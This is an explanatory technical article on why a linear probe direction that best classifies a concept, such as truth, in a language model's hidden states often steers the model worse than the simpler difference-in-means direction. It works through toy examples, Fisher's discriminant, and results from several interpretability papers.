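# Why the best-classifying probe direction is often not the best steering direction

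## Reading a concept from a hidden state and steering with it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. For every word or part of a word it has read, it holds a long list of numbers. Researchers read these numbers to find out whether a concept is present in the text (that a statement is true, say, or that a review is favourable), which is called probing. They also change the numbers while the model runs to push its output toward the concept, which is called steering. Both commonly rely on a single direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers often find this direction by training a classifier and then steer with it. In several experiments this has worked poorly, and a simpler direction with about the same or lower classification accuracy steered better.

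### Hidden states and labelled texts

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, has 32. After each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the hidden state and written h. Some papers call it the activation or the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the token's input embedding (the vector that represents the token before the first layer) plus everything the layers so far have added. Later layers work only from these vectors, so whatever the model goes on to do with a statement it has read depends on them. This makes them a useful place both to look for a concept and to intervene.

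A hidden state with several thousand entries is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, so taking one hidden state per text, usually at the last token, turns a collection of texts into a collection of points. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with short true and false statements built from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They ran the statements through LLaMA-2 models, kept the hidden state at the closing punctuation mark, and plotted the points along the two axes on which they varied most. In the larger models, the true and false statements formed two visibly separate clouds. But at one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, while the same statements with "not" inserted separated along a nearly perpendicular one.

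The labels define the concept, and a small change in them can greatly change a classifier's accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Given the same network's hidden states, linear classifiers reached 62 to 75% accuracy when they had to tell white discs from black ones, and 99% at the fourth of seven layers when they had to tell "my" discs from "yours".

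### One vector, two operations

Take a vector w with as many entries as h, and let its length be one. To read with w, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products:

score = w·h

A number comes out, and the model carries on as if nothing had happened. To steer with w, add a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model runs:

h becomes h + αw

The later layers now compute from a different vector, and the model's prediction of the next token may change.

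A toy example with two dimensions instead of several thousand shows how reading and steering relate. Let w = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" has the hidden state (2, 1) and the false statement "The city of Paris is in Japan" has (1, −2). Their scores (the dot products with w) are 2 and −1. Steering with α = 3 adds 3w to the false statement's hidden state, which moves it to (2.8, 0.4) and raises its score to 2, the same as the true statement's. Marks and Tegmark scale the vector they add in the same way, so that the average false statement gets the score of the average true one.

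The score reduces each vector to one number, and that number is the same for the pushed state (2.8, 0.4) and for (2, 1). The later layers receive all the entries, so they may respond differently to the two points.

When w has length one, adding αw to the hidden state raises the score along w by exactly α, regardless of what the model does next. A rising score is therefore no evidence that steering has worked. *RAPTOR* (2026), which trains classifiers on hidden states and steers with the resulting vectors, shows how much the score and the success of steering can differ. It picks the strength for each layer so that the classifier's own probability reaches about 0.9999 or 0.0001. By that measure, control was nearly perfect on every dataset, although the median strength was between 3.6 and 12.4 and some settings needed as much as 249. Because reaching the target probability does not guarantee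 good text, a language model also graded the steered outputs without being told which method had produced them.

### The terms

The simplest way to obtain w from labelled texts is the mean difference. Average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

The difference-in-means direction requires no training. Papers also call it DiffMean or the mass-mean direction, and several well-known steering methods use it under other names.

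A logistic-regression probe finds its direction by trial and correction. It turns the score into a probability, p = σ(w·h + b), where b is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to make a penalty small: −log p for each true statement and −log(1 − p) for each false one. A probe that gives "The city of Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 pays a penalty of about 0.1. If it gives the same 0.9 to "The city of Paris is in Japan", it pays about 2.3, so training works hardest on confident mistakes. (Statisticians have a third estimate, the covariance-adjusted direction, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, a table of how the points vary inside each cloud.)

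AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a direction separates true statements from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 5 and 3 and two false ones score 4 and 1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the length of w and the choice of cut-off don't affect it.

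Steering strength is the α in h + αw, the size of the vector we add to the hidden state. With α = 3, the false statement about Paris moved three units toward the true cloud. A value of α means little outside a particular model and layer. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker chose, a typical hidden state had a length of about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Adding a vector of length 5 changes the hidden state by half its length in LLaMA and by an eight-thousandth of its length in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker therefore state strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early method for making a model's answers more truthful, measures strength in standard deviations of the hidden values along the direction.

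*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports an S-shaped response to steering strength. Small pushes change behaviour roughly in proportion to their size, and the gains taper off as the push grows. Larger pushes also do more damage to the model's output.

That damage is the side effect, the change that steering causes in outputs unrelated to the concept. For example, a push toward "true" has a side effect if it alters how the model continues an encyclopedia sentence about a river. Sadeghi and Becker measure the side effect on neutral Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. This measure matters when comparing directions, since one may seem to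 steer better only because it disturbs the model more.

### Why probes become steering vectors

Researchers reuse probe directions for steering partly because it is convenient. A trained probe already provides a vector of the right size for the right layer, and adding it to the hidden state takes one line of code. Another reason is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states.

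The idea that a model represents a concept as a direction goes back to older models that assigned each word one fixed vector. In some of them, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggested a gender direction that one could add to a word's vector to change its gender. Researchers later applied the idea to large language models. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. A substantial share of the papers they classified assume the hypothesis to justify a probe or a steering vector, without testing it.

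*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that if the strength of a concept is the projection of the hidden state onto one direction, then the same direction can be used to detect the concept and to manipulate it. For example, projecting the hidden state onto a truth direction would measure how strongly truth is represented, and adding that direction to the hidden state would strengthen it.

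In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) run a model on paired texts, take the differences between the paired hidden states, and keep the axis along which those differences vary most. They call this axis the reading vector, because its dot product with a new hidden state predicts the concept. Their first control method adds this vector to the hidden state. They caution that a method that works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it. A second control method, which computes a new vector for each input from two contrasting prompts, proved considerably stronger.

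Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish measuring a concept with a linear probe from changing it by adding a vector, and show mathematically how the two are connected. The connection requires the causal inner product, a way of measuring lengths and angles under which concepts that can vary independently lie at right angles. As Lee and colleagues point out, it also concerns the model's last layer, because the argument starts from the formula that turns the final hidden state into next-token probabilities. Most steering uses the ordinary dot product and happens in the middle layers, where experiments find it most effective. The theory therefore leaves open whether the best probe direction is also the best steering direction under these conditions.

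### A tie at detection and a gap at steering

Two directions can detect a concept about equally well but differ widely in how well they steer. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ranks methods at both tasks over hundreds of concepts in two Gemma models. At detection, the mean difference had an average AUROC of 0.942 and the trained probe 0.940, a gap that was not statistically significant. At steering, the mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098, on a scale from 0 to 2 that rewards answers for showing the concept while remaining fluent and relevant.

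Wu and colleagues scaled both vectors to length one, added them to the hidden state in the same way, and tuned the strength separately for each method and concept. The vectors therefore differed mainly in direction. The two directions classified texts almost equally well, but their effects on the model's output differed by more than a factor of two. After their own experiments, Sadeghi and Becker advise against reusing a probe direction for steering without checking how well it steers.

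### Which direction steers best, and whether the model uses the concept

Discussions of such results often merge two questions. The first is which estimate of a concept's direction steers best: the mean difference, the probe or something between them. The second is whether the model's later layers make any use of the information about the concept that a classifier can extract.

Suppose a model reads "The city of Paris is in Japan" and has to say how many words the sentence contains. Its hidden states may well separate true statements from false ones, and a probe could find that separation with an AUROC near 1. But the correct count is seven whether or not the sentence is true, so a model that counts properly doesn't need the sentence's truth value, and there is no point in searching for a better truth direction. If the task is instead to say whether the sentence is true, the answer depends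 on something in the hidden state, and it makes sense to look for the direction that changes the answer most with the least side effect.

Lee and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. Representation formation means that some linear map predicts the label from the hidden state with an average error below a stated tolerance. Representation use means that a specified change to the hidden state alters the output as a change in the concept itself would. Probing accuracy is evidence only of formation, and it can overstate it, because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. To check for this, researchers devised control tasks, which give words random labels and test how well the probe learns them.

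Testing whether a model uses a direction requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an established test: find the direction that a probe decodes, remove it from the hidden states, and measure how much the model's performance drops. If performance barely drops, the model was probably not relying on that direction. Steering is the complementary test, which adds a direction to the hidden states instead of removing it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) uses steering to test whether a variable that can be read from the hidden states is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no causal connection to the output.

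A probe may therefore detect a concept well but steer badly either because the model does not use the concept or because the probe's direction is a poor one for a concept the model does use. Testing a second direction for the same concept at the same layer can help distinguish these explanations. If the mean difference steers where the probe fails, the output does respond to steering toward the concept, and the problem is the probe's direction. If every direction fails, both explanations remain possible.

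AxBench tested the mean difference and the probe on the same concepts in the same layers. How the model uses each concept was therefore the same for both methods, so it cannot explain why the mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098. It may help explain why both scores are so low on a scale that runs to 2.

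## Why a classifier tilts away from the mean difference

A probe and the mean difference come from the same labelled hidden states, but the mean difference depends only on the two class averages. A classifier's accuracy also depends on how widely the examples scatter around those averages, because even a large gap between the averages separates the classes poorly if the scores within each class spread over a larger range. Training therefore favours a direction with a smaller gap if it reduces the spread proportionally more.

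### A nuisance feature at an angle to truth

Marks and Tegmark explain the tilt with a hypothetical example. Truth shifts hidden states along one direction, and an unrelated feature, such as how formal a statement sounds, shifts them along another that is not perpendicular to the first. Such overlap is probably common, since a model that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all perpendicular.

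As a numerical example in two dimensions, suppose truth lies along (1, 0), with true statements averaging (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). The nuisance feature lies along (0.6, 0.8) and varies across statements with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in both classes. Random noise adds a variance of 0.25 on each axis.

The mean difference is (2, 0), so its score is just the first coordinate. The class averages are 2 apart on that score. Within a class, the nuisance feature contributes a variance of 0.6² × 4 = 1.44 and the noise another 0.25, which makes 1.69, or a standard deviation of 1.3. When scores follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, AUROC depends only on the ratio of gap to spread:

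AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random scores, one from each class, and both vary. The formula gives an AUROC of Φ(1.09), or 0.86, for the mean difference.

Turning the direction by 34°, to (0.83, −0.56), shrinks the gap from 2 to 1.65. But the new direction is almost perpendicular to the nuisance feature, so the standard deviation falls from 1.3 to 0.51 and the AUROC rises to 0.99. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes and on its own gives no information about truth. It helps because the classifier can use it to estimate the nuisance feature and subtract that estimate from the first coordinate.

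### The covariance-adjusted direction

The within-class covariance Σ records the variance along each axis and how the axes vary together. In the example its rows are (1.69, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.81). For any direction w, the gap between the average scores is w·Δμ, and the variance of the scores within a class is wᵀΣw (multiply Σ by w, then take the dot product with w). The best separation comes from the w that makes this ratio largest:

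(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = cΔμ, where c is a single number that affects only the length of w. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹, the matrix that undoes multiplication by Σ, gives the direction:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to length". Statisticians know this direction as Fisher's linear discriminant.

The formula is easier to follow along the cloud's principal axes, the perpendicular axes along which the points vary independently. In the example these are (0.6, 0.8), with variance 4.25, and (0.8, −0.6), with variance 0.25. The mean difference has a component of 1.2 along the noisy axis and 1.6 along the quiet one. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each component by the variance on its axis, which gives 0.28 and 6.4. Nearly all the weight is now on the quiet axis, and the resulting vector, (5.29, −3.61), points 34° away from the mean difference.

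The adjustment can fail when the data being classified has a different covariance from the data used to compute it. Marks and Tegmark apply the adjustment when a probe classifies new statements from the dataset it was trained on. On other datasets, where the nuisance features may vary differently, they use the plain mean difference.

### Why logistic regression finds the same direction

A logistic-regression probe never computes a covariance, yet in one standard case it arrives at Σ⁻¹Δμ. Suppose both classes are Gaussian clouds with the same covariance. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a hidden state h belongs to a true statement equal the log of the ratio of the two clouds' densities at h, plus a constant for how common true statements are. The log-density of a Gaussian cloud is a quadratic function of h. Because the two clouds share a covariance, their quadratic terms are identical and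 cancel, which leaves:

log-odds = (Σ⁻¹Δμ)·h + constant

The probe's formula, p = σ(w·h + b), assumes that the log-odds are linear in h, as they are here. The average training loss is lowest when p equals the true probability, so with enough data w converges to Σ⁻¹Δμ. In this case no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC. If the two clouds have different covariances, the quadratic terms don't cancel, and a linear probe can only approximate the true log-odds.

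### Fewer examples than dimensions

A labelled dataset often has fewer examples than the hidden state has dimensions. The estimated variance within a class is then zero in some directions, so computing Σ⁻¹ would require dividing by zero.

Logistic regression has a related problem. When there are more dimensions than training texts, some direction almost always separates the texts perfectly. Once every text is on the correct side, lengthening w moves each probability closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the penalty further, so the length grows without limit. Meanwhile, the direction of w approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest empty strip between the two classes. Only the texts at the edges of that strip determine this direction, so a few unusual texts can change it substantially.

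Regularisation, a penalty or correction that keeps an estimate stable, avoids both problems. Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to the variance in every direction before inverting:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When λ is very large, the differences in variance between the axes have little effect, and w points almost along the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, setting λ to the average variance of 2.25 gives a direction 21° from the mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.96. When there are too few examples and λ approaches zero, w keeps only the part of Δμ that lies in directions without any within-class variation. Every training text in a class then gets the same score, so the probe separates the training texts perfectly, but this is weak evidence that it will separate new ones.

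A penalty on the length of w in logistic regression has a similar effect. If it is very strong, w stays short and every prediction stays near the share of true statements in the data. Each example then contributes to w in proportion to its label minus that share, and the contributions add up to a multiple of Δμ. A logistic-regression probe can therefore end up near the mean difference or far from it, depending on the penalty strength, which experimenters usually choose for accuracy. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that probe directions, which it calls concept activation vectors, are sensitive to regularisation strength and the random seed, particularly when data are scarce.

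### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, argue that a classifier's weights are useful for decoding a signal, as a brain-computer interface must, but can be very misleading about where the signal originates, which a surgeon needs to know before cutting. Suppose one electrode records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1), and the electrode with no signal gets a weight as large as the one with it.

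They call such weights a filter, because they extract a signal from the data. The pattern describes how the signal shows up in the data: a change in the signal changes the recordings along the pattern. For a single linear classifier, the pattern is the filter multiplied by the covariance of the data and divided by the variance of the score:

pattern = Σ_h w / variance of w·h

Σ_h, the covariance of all the hidden states taken together, is the within-class covariance Σ plus a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ, which comes from the spread between the two class averages. When w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, multiplying w by Σ gives Δμ, and multiplying it by the added term gives another multiple of Δμ. The pattern of the optimal linear classifier is therefore the mean difference, up to length.

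In the two-dimensional example with equal numbers of true and false statements, Σ_h has rows (2.69, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.81). Multiplying it by the classifier's weights, (5.29, −3.61), gives (7.29, 0), which removes the weight on the second coordinate. Haufe and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation where only the first of two channels differs between the classes. The optimal classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), and the transformation turns them into (1, 0).

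Steering adds a vector to the data, so the pattern is the natural choice for it, while the filter suits reading. But transforming the filter into a pattern gives no independent support to the mean difference. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the recovered pattern depends on the classifier only through its predictions, since it measures how the data vary with the classifier's score. Using the labels instead of the score in the same calculation gives the mean difference directly, so a researcher with labelled texts gains nothing by training a probe first. A poor probe also makes the recovered pattern worse, and *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on brain recordings, advises caution with patterns from classifiers that decode badly.

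The mean difference can also be the wrong pattern. In the example, it contains only truth because the nuisance feature has the same average in both classes. Suppose instead that true statements score one unit higher on the nuisance feature, perhaps because someone wrote them more formally. The mean difference becomes (2.6, 0.8), and moving one unit along it adds 0.74 of truth and 0.37 of formality. The mean difference includes every feature whose average differs between the classes, whether or not that feature belongs to the concept.

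### Which push moves a later layer most

A pattern describes how the data vary with the concept, but steering works only through how the later layers respond. As a simple model, suppose that a later layer computes r·h for some weights r, and that the answer moves toward "true" as this number grows. Real layers are not linear, but a smooth function is nearly linear for a small push. A push δ changes the number by r·δ, and the goal is to make r·δ as large as possible within some limit on δ.

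If the length of δ is limited, the best push is along r. So if the later layer weighted the hidden state exactly as the optimal classifier does, the classifier's direction would be the best push of a given length. The tilt alone is therefore no reason to prefer the mean difference for steering.

The mean difference comes out ahead under a different limit. Hidden states vary a great deal along some axes and very little along others, so a push of a given length may be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. Later layers learned to process hidden states from the usual range, and extreme ones may disturb them in unrelated ways. It therefore makes sense to measure a push in standard deviations of the data, by

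√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

In a Gaussian cloud, all pushes with the same value carry the class average to points of equal density, which makes them equally typical of the data. Making r·δ largest for a fixed value requires Σ⁻¹δ to point along r, so the best push is

δ ∝ Σr

Suppose a later layer is close to linear, weighs the hidden state like the optimal classifier (r = Σ⁻¹Δμ), and tolerates larger pushes in directions where the hidden state normally varies more. Then the best push is Σr = Δμ, the mean difference.

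The two-dimensional example shows how much these conditions matter. The table compares pushes for three possible sets of weights r. A unit push covers 2.00 standard deviations along the covariance-adjusted direction and 1.63 along the mean difference, so in the last column the covariance-adjusted push is shortened to 0.81 to make the two equally typical.

| Weights of the later layer | Unit push, mean difference | Unit push, covariance-adjusted | Equally typical push, covariance-adjusted |
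|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along the truth direction | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| (0.83, −0.56), the optimal classifier | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| (1, −0.75), the amount of truth with the nuisance removed | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.02 |

When the later layer matches the optimal classifier, the mean difference wins among equally typical pushes, but only by 0.83 to 0.81. The size of this advantage depends on where truth lies relative to the noisy axis. With these variances, it could be at most a factor of 2.2, if truth lay almost along that axis.

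The last row is for a later layer that has separated truth from the nuisance feature perfectly. A unit push along the covariance-adjusted direction adds 1.25 units of truth and removes 0.71 units of the nuisance feature, while a unit push along the mean difference adds one unit of truth and nothing else. The covariance-adjusted push therefore moves truth further but also changes the nuisance feature. If that feature is formality, the model's answers may also become less formal. In Marks and Tegmark's picture, the main argument for the mean difference is that it has fewer side effects.

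The mean difference can also be justified without assuming anything about r. Adding Δμ to the hidden states of false statements moves their average onto that of the true ones, so any later layer that computes r·h gets the same average result as for true statements, whatever r is. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that adding the mean difference alters the hidden states least among all edits that multiply the hidden state by a matrix, add a vector, and move one class average onto the other. No other such edit does as well if the states vary in every direction. The guarantee covers only averages and requires adding the full Δμ, whereas experimenters usually tune the strength.

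### The worst-case argument

Nobody knows r in practice, so Nora Belrose asks which push is safest without knowing it, in a post on the blog of the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI. Her argument allows for noisy or slightly off-target labels, where the model relies on a concept related but not identical to the labelled one.

The argument requires the model's concept to have a linear predictor, r·h plus a constant, with a lower average loss on the researcher's labels than always guessing the same probability. The loss must be convex and must fall as the score moves toward the correct label, as the logistic-regression loss does.

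It follows that r·Δμ is positive. If it were not, the true statements would have an average score no higher than that of the false ones. Replacing each score by its class average cannot raise a convex penalty. Replacing both class averages by the overall average cannot raise it either, because the true statements' score rises or stays the same and the false statements' score falls or stays the same. Every statement now has the same score, so the original predictor was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, any r for which r·Δμ is positive can beat a constant guess after suitable rescaling.

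Among pushes of length one, the one along the mean difference has the best worst-case effect over all such r. It always moves the result in the right direction, because r·Δμ is positive. For any other direction, some permitted r makes the push move the result the wrong way.

Belrose's proof of this last step lets the part of r perpendicular to Δμ be arbitrarily large. The assumption usually rules this out, because a very large perpendicular part would spread the scores so much that the predictor did worse than a constant guess. The conclusion still holds, because an r of modest size is enough to make a push in any other direction backfire.

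However, this guarantee is weak. It covers only the sign of the effect, and the size can be arbitrarily close to zero if r is almost perpendicular to Δμ. The permitted weights also include very poor predictors. In the two-dimensional example, a push along the covariance-adjusted direction backfires only for weights whose AUROC is below 0.65. If the model's own predictor is better than that, the push does not backfire, and this reason to prefer the mean difference does not apply.

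If the model's predictor must have an AUROC of at least 0.9 and r has length one, the safest push in the example lies 29° from the mean difference, close to the covariance-adjusted direction at 34°. A unit push changes the result by at least 0.63 along the mean difference and at least 0.89 along the covariance-adjusted direction. The worst-case argument for the mean difference is therefore strongest when the labels are a poor guide to what the model uses. The argument also assumes that the model uses something related to the labels. That assumption may fail for a model that is counting the words in a sentence, and r·Δμ could then have either sign.

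However, erasing a two-valued concept so that no linear classifier can detect it requires removing the mean difference direction, because a linear classifier cannot beat a constant guess once the class averages are equal. In the example, removing this direction leaves an AUROC of 0.5, while removing the covariance-adjusted direction instead leaves an axis that still separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.65.

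### When the two directions coincide

The probe direction Σ⁻¹Δμ points the same way as Δμ exactly when Δμ lies along a principal axis of the within-class cloud, because dividing by the variance then changes only the length of Δμ. This happens when the cloud is equally wide in all directions or when every nuisance feature is perpendicular to truth. In the example, moving the nuisance feature from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) would remove the tilt.

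Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Genesis Steering*, where they compute mean differences from a model's own fine-tuning data. They assume that all the hidden states together form an elliptical cloud and that a flat boundary, perpendicular to one of the cloud's principal axes, separates the classes. The cloud on each side of the boundary is then symmetric around that axis, so the mean difference must lie along it, which is also the shortest way across the boundary. They call the assumption mild because the axis need not be one along which the states vary widely. But a nuisance feature that overlaps with truth turns the principal axes away from the truth direction, so the assumption excludes the case that Marks and Tegmark describe.

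Measurements suggest that this tilt is common. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, the probe end of their family of directions had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, an angle of roughly 63° to 76°. If later layers weighed hidden states as those probes do, a push along the mean difference would have only a quarter to a half of the effect of an equally long push along the probe direction. For truthfulness, they found that the push along the probe direction had the weaker effect. A simple prediction that counts only the part of a push along the mean difference correctly located the best steering directions for both concepts in all three models. The later layers therefore seem to respond to truth differently from the classifier that detects it best.

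## Early tests of trained probes against the mean difference

Researchers trying to make language models more truthful first found in 2023 that a trained probe can steer worse than the mean difference. Their models were mostly Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and are small or old by current standards. Most of the tests covered a single concept.

### Choosing where to push and which way

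In *Inference-Time Intervention*, a team at Harvard University found that a probe on LLaMA-7B's internal vectors was about 40 percentage points better at telling true answers from false ones than the model was at giving true answers. The team tried to close this gap by shifting those vectors in a direction associated with true answers.

The test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the unmodified model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The steered model answered that the pieces will break.

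The team steered the outputs of attention heads instead of the whole hidden state. An attention head is a component of a layer that gathers information from the tokens so far and adds a vector to the hidden state. For every head in every layer, the team trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, using the head's output at the last token of the answer. They measured accuracy on a held-out fifth of the examples. Many probes did no better than chance, and the best one, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

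They then ranked the heads by this accuracy and pushed only the top ones, 48 in their preferred setting. At each new token, the output x of a chosen head changes like this:

x becomes x + ασθ

Here θ is a direction of length one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is the steering strength. An α of 15 means a push of 15 standard deviations, so the same α gives a longer push along directions where the outputs vary more. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the standard deviation is 1.64 along the mean difference and 0.97 along the probe direction, so the push along the mean difference would be 1.7 times as long. The team tuned α separately for each direction, which should remove most of this advantage.

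They tried four choices of θ on the same kind of head: the probe's weights, the mean difference, a direction found by contrast-consistent search, and a random direction. Contrast-consistent search is an unsupervised method that looks for a direction separating a statement from its opposite without knowing which of them is true. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, and the main score multiplies the two rates. Without the second rate, a model could get a perfect score by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

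| Direction | Best α | True × informative (%) | Side effect (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | – | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

Steering with the mean difference raised the score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe, but it also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than four times as much. For small pushes, the gain grows in proportion to the strength and the divergence in predictions grows with its square. If that holds here, weakening the mean-difference push until its divergence matched the probe's 0.06 would leave a gain of about 5.6 points, only slightly more than the probe's. This estimate is rough, and Sadeghi and Becker later ran a proper comparison at a fixed side effect. However, the search over α included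 stronger pushes along the probe direction, and the team did not find them worth the added side effects.

The scores also varied between runs, with a reported standard deviation over five runs of about 0.05 for the mean difference and 0.01 for the probe. These seem more likely to be fractions (5 points and 1 point) than percentage points, because the divergence of the mean-difference push varied by about a quarter of its value. If so, the 7.5-point gap between the two directions is larger than the noise, but not by much.

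The winning method still used probe accuracy to choose which heads to push. Pushing every head along its mean difference scored 35.4, barely better than pushing only the selected heads along the probe direction. A single probe trained on all the heads' outputs together was slightly more accurate, at 84.4%. Pushing the individual entries with the largest weights in this probe made 55.3% of the answers true, but the combined score was only 39.2 and the divergence rose to 1.95.

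So the probes were useful for choosing which heads to steer, but the mean difference gave a better steering direction. The team did not try 48 heads chosen at random or by another measure, so part of the benefit may have come from steering fewer heads.

### Making a model call false statements true

A TruthfulQA score depends on the judges, the phrasing of the answers and whether the model answers. Marks and Tegmark used a narrower output, asking LLaMA-2 models to label simple statements "TRUE" or "FALSE" and testing whether steering could reverse the label.

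They also used interventions, not probe accuracy, to choose where to steer. Their prompt contained two labelled examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved every hidden state. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its saved counterpart and recording how far the model's answer moved toward "TRUE". This procedure is called patching.

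Patching had a large effect at the name of the city in the early layers, at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it in the middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the late layers, where the model's answer was already determined. Marks and Tegmark thought the middle group held information about the whole statement, including whether it was true. They trained their probes on the deepest hidden state in this group, which in the 13-billion-parameter model was at layer 15 over the full stop.

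They trained on statements that concerned cities or compared two numbers, and steered on translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". They added the direction to every hidden state in the middle group for a false statement and subtracted it for a true one.

The measure of success is the normalised indirect effect. Let PD be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. Write PD⁺ for true statements, PD⁻ for false ones and PD⁻* for false ones after the push. Then:

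effect = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

Suppose the average is −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones. A push that raises the average for false statements to 0.27 has an effect of 0.77. An effect of 0 means the push did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones "TRUE". The formula for pushing true statements toward "FALSE" swaps the roles of the two classes.

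The first number in each table cell is the effect of pushing false statements toward "TRUE", and the second is the effect of pushing true statements toward "FALSE".

| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
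| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |

On the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference had the largest effect in every comparison, usually by a factor of two or more. Contrast-consistent search, which Marks and Tegmark could run only where they had opposite statements, also had a much smaller effect than the mean difference. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller. Nearly every direction switched the model's answers on true statements to "FALSE" almost completely, which left little room for a difference, and logistic regression was slightly ahead in two cases. It is also unclear whether the steering was applied in the right place in the larger model, because patching had found the middle group in its hidden states for statements about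 cities, but not for the Spanish translations on which Marks and Tegmark tested the steering.

Marks and Tegmark report very similar accuracies on the Spanish statements for all three methods. When trained on both kinds of number comparison, for example, every method classified more than 95% of these statements correctly in the two larger models. The result is that directions with almost equal accuracy had very different steering effects, not that the less accurate direction steers better.

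### How much the length of the push explains

Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raises the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. This scaling makes the logistic-regression push shorter than the mean-difference push.

Let w be the probe's direction with length one, and let the push be cw. The scaling then requires:

w·(μ₀ + cw) = w·μ₁

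Since w·w = 1, this gives

c = w·Δμ = ‖Δμ‖ cos φ

where ‖Δμ‖ is the length of the mean difference and φ is the angle between the two directions. For the mean difference itself the angle is zero, so the push is the full Δμ. The logistic-regression push is shorter by a factor of cos φ. In the two-dimensional example, the mean-difference push has length 2 and the other has length 1.65.

The comparison is still useful despite the pushes' unequal lengths, because both raise the probe's score by the same amount, w·Δμ. If the later layers weighted the hidden state as the probe does, the two pushes would work equally well. Their effects were 0.13 and 0.77, which is evidence that the later layers respond to something other than the probe's score.

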